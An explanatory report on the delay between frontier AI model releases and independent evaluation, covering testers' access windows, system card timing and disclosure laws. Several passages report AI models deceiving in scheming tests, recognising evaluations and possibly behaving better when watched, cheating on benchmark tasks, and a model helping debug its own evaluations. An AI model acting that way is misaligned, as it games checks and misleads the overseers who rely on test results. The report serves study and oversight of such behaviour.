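# The delay between frontier AI model releases and independent evaluation

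## Dates, intervals and who does the testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer tests it before release and publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Independent evaluation is testing by anyone else, including private research groups, government institutes, benchmark operators and academics. A few of these evaluators get access days or weeks before release, and the others start when the public does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

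Until independent evaluators publish results, customers and governments have little besides the developer's own account of what a new model can do. The length of this delay depends on which start and end dates one chooses and whose tests one counts.

### Who tests, and what they want to know

Developers test their models to inform their own decisions, such as which safeguards to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to capability levels. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

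Independent testers are private organisations, and each has a speciality. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results. It assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, deceive researchers about its abilities, sabotage their work, or keep itself running without human help. Apollo Research built tests to provoke deception, and GPT-5's reasoning version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for its predecessor, o3. SecureBio works on biological risk and helped write the virology questions OpenAI used.

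Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some of the same models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the purpose is to help governments identify and anticipate emerging risks.

To compare many models on one scale, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive an ECI score, so it can have individual scores for some time without appearing on the index.

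Academics mostly want to know whether AI can do a particular job. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. Their audit covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

### The sequence of events

The table lists the events that matter for measuring delay, in their usual order, with the place where an outsider might find each date.

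| Event | Where to look for the date |
|---|---|
| Internal deployment: the developer's own staff or systems start using the model | Rarely public |
| First tester access | The tester's report or the system card, if either gives it |
| End of access | The same places, less often |
| Release: customers or the public can first use the model | The developer's announcement |
| System card | The card itself |
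| Tester's report | The report, or the system card if the findings appear only there |
| Government report | The same |
| First independent benchmark score | The operator's results page |
| Journal article | The journal; the date of the testing itself is often missing |

Two intervals come out of this. The access window is the number of days during which a tester can use the model before release:

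access window = (end of access or release, whichever is earlier) − first access

The publication lag belongs to a particular result, so one model has many of them:

publication lag = date of publication − date of release

The lag is positive if the result appeared after the model's public release, negative if it appeared before, and zero if it appeared on the same day.

Testers may spend part of an access window waiting for information they need about the model, so the window is only an upper limit on testing time. In November 2025, METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It sent OpenAI questions about the model on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November.

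Some newer arrangements do not fit the definition. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work continuously inside a developer's offices with employee-like access. This access could run through several releases without an end date, but the publication lag of each finding would still be measurable.

### A worked example: METR and GPT-5

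Unusually full dates are available for METR's test of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of public statements about access, lists three. METR received its first checkpoint (a saved version of the model at one point in training) on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The first two dates are second-hand, from a compilation that an AI model drafted and miclchen spot-checked. OpenAI confirms the release date and says METR's work took three weeks.

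How long did METR have?

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First checkpoint to release | 28 days |
| First checkpoint to preliminary results | 22 days |
| The evaluation, as METR and OpenAI describe it | 3 weeks |
| Preliminary results to release | 6 days |
| Release to publication of METR's conclusions in the system card | 0 days |

The 28 days measure how early OpenAI gave METR access. The figure of 22 days or three weeks is a closer measure of the effort behind the findings, and the six days are the time OpenAI had left to act on the preliminary results. The length of METR's access is known only to fall between the figures in the first two rows, because miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until release day.

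The choice of end date can decide whether a test counts as long enough. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. There were 20 weekdays from 10 July to the release, but only 16 to the preliminary results, which is too short by that standard.

Other groups also tested GPT-5, for different lengths of time. OpenAI says two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the product with prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Microsoft's red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent "several weeks" on it, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so is hardly independent. OpenAI reports that over 400 external testers worked more than 5,000 hours across all its red-teaming campaigns. That averages about 12 hours each, but these figures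 don't show how many calendar days any tester had.

The delay could also be measured from a much earlier date, when the company starts using the model internally. METR told OpenAI that if it had found serious risks of the kind it was looking for, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access, because those risks apply to use inside the company and to theft of the model. On that view, the 28 days before release are already part of the delay. Outsiders mostly have to guess how long a model was in internal use before release. In its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for similarly capable models having been in internal use 60 days before release, a figure it chose before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject.

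The system card also has more than one date. The GPT-5 card appeared on release day, but on 24 April 2026 OpenAI added a section on how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning. The publication lag for those results is 260 days, though using the date at the top of the card would give a lag of zero.

### Where the dates mislead

Testers may examine a different model from the one customers get. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this happens. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that it should regard the second as final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Describing this evaluation as two weeks long is accurate but generous, since METR sent the draft ten days after first getting access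 and only two days after learning of the bug. METR collected the results in its final report after the bug notice, except where the report refers to an early checkpoint.

A longer window does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on external access that a model can change significantly during 20 business days, so testers who start early may study a version too different from the eventual product. The mismatch is avoidable, since METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026.

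Even after release, it can be hard to tell which version of a model a result describes. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5. The system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models, while OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't link the two, so an auditor cannot know which version produced the published safety scores. A year later, OpenAI used one name for two models at once. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while users of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July version. Anyone computing the lag for a "GPT-5.6 Sol" benchmark score from that month needs the date of the version tested.

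Previews also make the release date ambiguous. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June 2026, and Epoch AI dates the model's release to 9 July, which makes the publication lag −13 days. If a developer opens a model to selected customers two weeks before everyone else, a report published with the preview has a lag of zero days from the preview and about −14 days from the general release. Both figures are valid, but averaging lags across models with and without previews causes problems, so limited previews need their own date.

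Most access windows are not public. miclchen lists only models for which someone has disclosed an exact or approximate period, and warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. The list has eight entries for OpenAI, four for Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and one for Google DeepMind, given only as "a number of weeks" in 2024. It has none for xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer, so any trend in the data mostly reflects what two companies disclosed. Brundage and colleagues attribute the lack of disclosure to the contracts under which developers grant access, which are negotiated individually and rarely made public. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

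METR says it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its GPT-5.6 Sol report, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But under contracts like this, a finished test could in principle stay unpublished, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been run.

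Academic papers often omit the date of testing, which readers need to judge how far the tested models were behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full give this date.

Models without results distort the averages most of all. Suppose that a tester has reported on three of five models, 10, 20 and 30 days after their release, and that the other two have been out for 100 days with no report. The average of the known delays is 20 days, but the average for all five models will be at least 52. Statisticians call the two missing delays censored observations, because they are known only to exceed the time elapsed so far. The median for the five models is 30 days however long the last two take, so it is the safer summary as long as more than half of the models have results. If some models will never have a result, the median needs to be reported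 with the share of models tested.

Censoring can also create a false trend. For models released a month ago, every result available today arrived within a month. A chart of known lags by release date will therefore dip at its recent end even if testers have not sped up.

The model reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include none between those on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Epoch AI scores it slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. An average delay calculated from METR's reports leaves out Claude Opus 5, although it had been available for 60 days by the date of the Opus 5.5 report.

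### Delay as a share of a model's time at the frontier

Thirty days meant less in 2023 than it does now, because models then stayed at the top for longer. A relative measure takes this into account:

share = publication lag ÷ days at the frontier

On a strict reading, a model's days at the frontier run from its release until another model beats its ECI score. The share is the lag between release and the evaluation result, divided by those days, so a share above 100% means the model had already lost the lead when the result appeared. The table uses a constant 30-day lag for five models, and their days at the frontier are calculated from Epoch AI's release dates.

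| Model | In the lead | Days | Share with a 30-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 | 9% |
| o1 | December 2024 to March 2025 | 104 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March to April 2025 | 16 | 188% |
| GPT-5 | August to October 2025 | 61 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April to June 2026 | 47 | 64% |

The tester in this example is as fast in 2026 as in 2023, but the share is seven times as large. The share can rise even while the lag in days falls, if leads shorten faster than the lag does.

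Nearly all of the shortening in those rows came in one step, when GPT-4 lost first place. Epoch AI stresses that GPT-4 was exceptional, since no later model has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. The ten completed leads that began between March 2025 and April 2026 lasted from 16 to 61 days, with no clear trend. Between 2023 and 2024, the same evaluation delay came to take up a much larger share of a model's time in first place, but these dates give little reason to think that share has kept growing at that rate.

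A small difference in scores can also change the measure a lot. GPT-5 lost its lead to GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version from the same company, by 0.29 points, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. If GPT-5's lead is instead counted until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November 2025, the lead lasted 103 days and the share falls from 49% to 29%. A model that never led has no share, and the current leader's final share is unknown because its lead hasn't ended. People also keep using models after better ones appear, so a late result can still be useful to them. The share is most useful for showing whether outside evidence arrives while a model is still the most capable one available, which is when its new abilities, and any new dangers, are least familiar.

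## When developers publish system cards

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were publishing their system cards on release day or at most a couple of days later. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI and Google each published the card for a major model about three weeks after its release, and OpenAI released one model without a card.

The table lists the best-known late and missing system cards of 2025 alongside some newer releases. It includes the late cases because they were late, so an average of the last column would be meaningless.

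| Developer | Model | Release | Card | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | 25 Feb 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 Nov 2026 | 17 Nov 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | By 11 Nov 2026 | 0–2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 22 |
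| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | By 19 Feb 2026 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 17 Jul to 20 Aug 2025 | 8–42 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | 5 Apr 2025 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Jan 2025, without safety results | 0 |

OpenAI's dates are the easiest to check because it prints a publication date at the top of each card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are both dated the day of the model's release. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) confirms the release date for GPT-6.2.

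Anthropic published the system card for its newest models no more than two days after announcing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and the commentator Mowshowitz had published a long review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by 11 November.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* mostly gives the date each card was last updated, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. Treating that as the date of first publication would give a delay of 94 days instead of 22. The date is more useful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google last updated that card on release day, so it must have been ready by then. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, shows an update on 13 October 2026.

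Meta and DeepSeek publish model cards alongside their downloadable models. DeepSeek also published a technical report with R1, but did not publish the model's safety results until the *Nature* version of the report appeared on 17 September 2025. That was 240 days after release, although the table shows zero days.

### The reasons developers gave in 2025

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. At launch it ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company first offered the feature to Pro subscribers, who pay the most. A day later, OpenAI added a note promising to publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the same day Plus subscribers got access.

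The commentary *We're in Deep Research* describes the rule OpenAI was following, which requires disclosure for a release to Plus users, free users or software developers but not for a release to Pro users alone. But a Pro subscriber could make up to 100 queries a month from the first day, and OpenAI opened the feature to Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area three days after launch. The new model was also a large step up from o1, scoring 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, against o1's 9.1%, though it had web browsing and o1 did not.

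OpenAI says it had finished its safety testing and internal reviews before the launch and had rated the model "Medium" risk, so it could have published those results at launch. It ran further tests while access was limited, which may explain why the full card took longer.

Google gave a similar reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a card (Fortune, 2025).

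An experimental model may change before its general release and leave an early card out of date, which is a reason to wait. But developers can update a card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 9 May. The "experimental" label was also hard to reconcile with Google's claim that the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins". Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place on Epoch AI's index for 16 days, and its users waited longer than that for the card.

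An experimental model may also never get a card. Google's list has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote explaining that the company released it "as an experimental model only".

Google's delayed model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager". In the opening paragraph of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but the paragraph no longer includes that promise in the 9 May version. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, Fortune (2025) reported in August. At a 2024 summit Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in testing.

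OpenAI argued that it did not need to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This is defensible on overall capability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of it at the time. OpenAI advertised large gains in coding, and paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites 80% of the time, but the comparison was with GPT-4o, a much older model.

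The argument is weaker as a reason to publish nothing. A model can be behind the frontier and still be easier to misuse than its predecessors, and users can't tell without test results. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, scored higher. GPT-4.1 did much better, at 0.96, on jailbreaks written by people. A system card would normally include results like these.

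xAI is not known to have given any reason for the delay with Grok 4. Microsoft, which offers the model to its own customers, lists 9 July 2025 as the release date. On 17 July there was no card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the words "last updated" in front of its date, 20 August, so an earlier version may have existed and 42 days is the longest the delay can have been. xAI couldn't have used OpenAI's argument, because its card describes Grok 4 as setting a new state of the art on difficult benchmarks. Microsoft's own tests found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, and more likely to produce harmful content.

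xAI was prompt with the next model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on release day. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous knowledge such as weapons and hacking. The Grok 4.5 card has a different emphasis. In it SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, gives the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful. A card's date doesn't reveal how much of the card is about risk.

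### Results that arrive after the card

Developers also publish some results long after the card. The largest study of this is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). It scored developers' reports on 186 models from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) in seven categories, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. It counted 1,302 entries from developers at release (87%) and 191 later (13%).

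The 87% figure appears to include every category in which a developer reported nothing, because 186 release-time reports times seven categories is exactly 1,302 entries. Only 8% of those reports mentioned working conditions, for example, so that category alone would account for 171 empty entries. Unless at least as large a share of the 191 later entries is blank, more than 13% of actual results came late.

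Some reports appeared long after the models they covered. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results appeared about 18 months later. Figures on the environmental impact of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six and 18 months after release. The later reports tended to be more thorough than those published at release, but they were less useful to anyone who had already chosen a model.

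Reuel and colleagues warn that the late results are too few for more than preliminary observations. Their search ended in October 2025, so it would have missed anything developers published later about that year's models. Because they left out subjects such as biosecurity, the 13% figure doesn't apply to tests for dangerous capabilities.

They also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models. One, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us".

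### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

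The reasons that developers gave in 2025 would mostly not work under this law:

- **Limited release.** Deployment means making a model available to a third party, and Pro subscribers are third parties. A company in OpenAI's position would owe the report on the first day.
- **Experimental status.** The law has no exemption for models labelled experimental. It does exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a developer might try to describe a public trial in those terms.
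- **Not at the frontier.** The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, more than 10^26 operations, and not by its rank. Whether GPT-4.1 would count is impossible to tell from outside, because OpenAI has not published the figure.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, sets the same deadline. Illinois has a related law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to check it.

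The European Union's arrangement is looser on timing, and most of the reporting is not public. Companies that sign its code of practice, which also sets the 20-business-day testing period, agree to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. They may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report without undue delay. That three-week extension is about as long as the public waited for the Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro cards. The code asks for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and sets no deadline for it. OpenAI's published EU summary of the data used to train GPT-6 Astra falls under a separate duty.

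OpenAI's and Google's 2026 releases in the table met the California deadline, and Anthropic's very probably did. Whether Grok 4.20 met it depends on whether any customer had access before 7 April 2026, the date on its card. Two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) declared that its safety framework complied, but a framework is a standing policy, and each new model still needs its own report. Compliance with the European code is a matter between the companies and the AI Office, and outsiders can't check it.

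The main dispute so far is about what the cards contain. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law with its Astra releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. This is an allegation, not a legal finding. If it is right, a developer can publish a long card on release day and still leave out something the law requires.

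OpenAI also revised the Astra card six days after release. According to the card's change log, the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

These dates don't measure how much independent testing a model received. A developer could publish its card on the same day whether it gave outside testers a month with the model or no access at all. California's law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

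## How long outside testers get before release

Since autumn 2024, private testers have usually had one to three weeks with a new frontier model before its release, and occasionally less, with no clear trend over time. Testing of GPT-4 and GPT-4o lasted months, but those periods cover whole programmes with many participants, and the published figures don't show how long any one person had. Some testers said in July 2026 that their time had fallen from weeks to days, but too few testing periods from that year are public to confirm or refute this.

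### The disclosed windows

miclchen's AI-drafted compilation is a useful starting list, but its entries need checking. Four of them match the original documents. OpenAI (2025) reports METR's week with GPT-4.5 in that model's system card, and OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini gives METR 15 days. METR's own report covers GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has the dates for Apollo Research. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 come from Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on external access. Where the last column names miclchen, the figure rests on the compilation's quotations.

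| Model | Release | Tester | Disclosed period | What the period covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Individual experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to release | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" | Access, perhaps partly after release | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 10 weeks | Start of the programme to release | miclchen |
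| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | The work | OpenAI; miclchen |
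| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not named | 1 week | Access | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | The work | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Apollo Research | A week or less | Access | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | The work | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | At most 12 days | First access to release | Anthropic |
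| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | METR | No dates given | – | METR |

The table covers only private testers. It ends with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether testing windows changed with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, or Gemini 4. The developers may still have disclosed information about these models.

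METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments". METR's findings placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, which seemed to agree with some of OpenAI's internal results that the company had shared. So a week was enough for a rough check of the developer's numbers. OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, which made a short test less worrying than it would have been for most of the other models.

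OpenAI says that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days", while METR says it was done "over only three weeks". Both are right if OpenAI counted only working days, since three weeks contain 15. Otherwise, METR may have included preparation or writing that OpenAI left out. The six-day difference is nearly as large as the drop from three weeks for GPT-5 to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so small changes between models don't mean much. The online copy of the o3 system card is also misdated 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released the model.

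Other rows are even less precise. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, but it may have had the model for longer. Charnock and colleagues write in one place that Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in another that outside evaluators had one week. The UK's institute got the model exactly seven days before release, so the two descriptions may only reflect different ways of counting the same period. According to miclchen, Anthropic called the arrangement "fairly short notice".

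SecureBio had eight days, from Thursday 2 April to Thursday 9 April, to test two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Six of those days were weekdays, so if SecureBio ran its full set of biology tests on both checkpoints, it had about three working days for each.

The longest periods in the table are also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, but did not say when the experts first used the model or for how long. Red-teaming of GPT-4o began in early March 2024 and continued until late June, after the release. Participants tested different checkpoints in phases. The last phase involved 65 people testing near-final versions, and anyone who joined for that phase would have had less than the full ten weeks before release.

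Gemini 1.5 Pro's testers had a checkpoint from February 2024, the month of the model's release, so some of their "number of weeks" of testing probably came after the release. According to Google's technical report, some groups worked on the tests full time and others for one to three days a week. Two groups with the same access could therefore have spent very different amounts of time testing, with one working up to five times as many days as the other.

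The number of days also doesn't show how much of the model a tester could examine. For GPT-4.5, METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding tool. METR needs this kind of access to tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because a safeguard interfered. A shorter test with better access might reveal more than a longer one without it. But METR gave no dates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI gave it more access but less time.

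### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which means secretly pursuing their own goals against the wishes of the people they work for. According to OpenAI, Apollo instructs the model to pursue a goal strongly and puts it in situations where scheming would be the most effective way to succeed. This works only if the model believes the situation is real, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone.

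Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

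Anthropic published this account in the system card, in a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. According to the summary, nobody should take the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic described the engagement as inconclusive and said it was still interested in working with Apollo. It released the model based on its other evidence.

Anthropic did not say when Apollo's access ended. The release came twelve days after the first checkpoint, but according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter. Those twelve days included only eight weekdays before release day.

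The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, took the summary to mean that Apollo did not get enough time. That is a fair reading, although the summary doesn't indicate whether Apollo asked for an extension or how long the new experiments would have taken. He also worried that Anthropic was interested in outside testing only if testers could finish it in three days, but this is speculation.

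It's also not clear that a few more weeks would have solved the problem. Apollo had already raised the same concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 129 days before Claude Opus 4.6, whose low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested. Testers can develop better scenarios between releases, but only with older models, and a newer model may still recognize those scenarios as tests. When the UK institute showed models two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 62% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 72% and Claude Opus 4.6 80%.

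Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thought the testers' methods were a more likely cause of the model recognizing tests than its abilities, because test scenarios share wording and components that a model can easily learn to spot. The UK institute's results give this some support. The institute used different scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because it had usable scenarios, the institute could report findings after just three working days, though it warned that the model might behave differently outside tests. A tester that needs new scenarios may produce nothing in four times as long.

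Anthropic's own experiments suggest that Apollo was right to be cautious. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, became modestly more common. Tests that the model recognises therefore probably understate its misbehaviour slightly.

Anthropic was also "under time pressure" in its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, and used the model extensively to debug the evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model in this position could influence the measurement of its own capabilities. It didn't think the risk was significant, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is somewhat circular if that finding relied even partly on evaluations the model had helped to fix.

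Apollo's decision is public only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A tester that gives up usually has no report to publish, and the developer controls the system card. OpenAI has the final say over which parts of a tester's findings go into its system card, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

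### What testers and companies say

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. People involved in the testing said it was less thorough and lacked sufficient resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder summarises the report in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

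The newspaper's report that testers had only days with o3 doesn't match METR's access, which lasted at least 15 days. But Apollo, the security company Pattern Labs, and the British and American government institutes also tested o3, and OpenAI's system card doesn't list how long they had access, so some of them may well have had only days. The newspaper may also be comparing different things, since six months is the total time OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, while "days" is how long testers had with o3.

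Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. A former employee had called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI disagreed, saying the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released.

Automation works well where a suitable test already exists. METR runs a model on a fixed set of tasks to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes with 50% success. More computing power makes those runs faster, but people still have to read some of the results. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff judged that 14 of them were cheating. Counting those 14 as failures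 reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Automation would have helped Apollo even less, because it needed tests nobody had designed yet.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests only on older, less capable models. These tests require special datasets and extra training of the model, known as fine-tuning, to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement to do this, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Developers are most likely to drop tests of this kind when the schedule is shortened, although cost could also explain why OpenAI skipped them on newer models.

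In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints across the industry, with some testers saying they were getting far less time before release, in some cases "just days instead of weeks". Axios didn't say how many testers said this or which models they meant, and it didn't include any company's response about the length of access. SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5 are consistent with this account, but SecureBio hasn't published an earlier testing period to compare them with.

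Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies grant access voluntarily. He attributed short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. It also gives testers a reason not to complain under their own names, which may be why so much of the testimony is anonymous.

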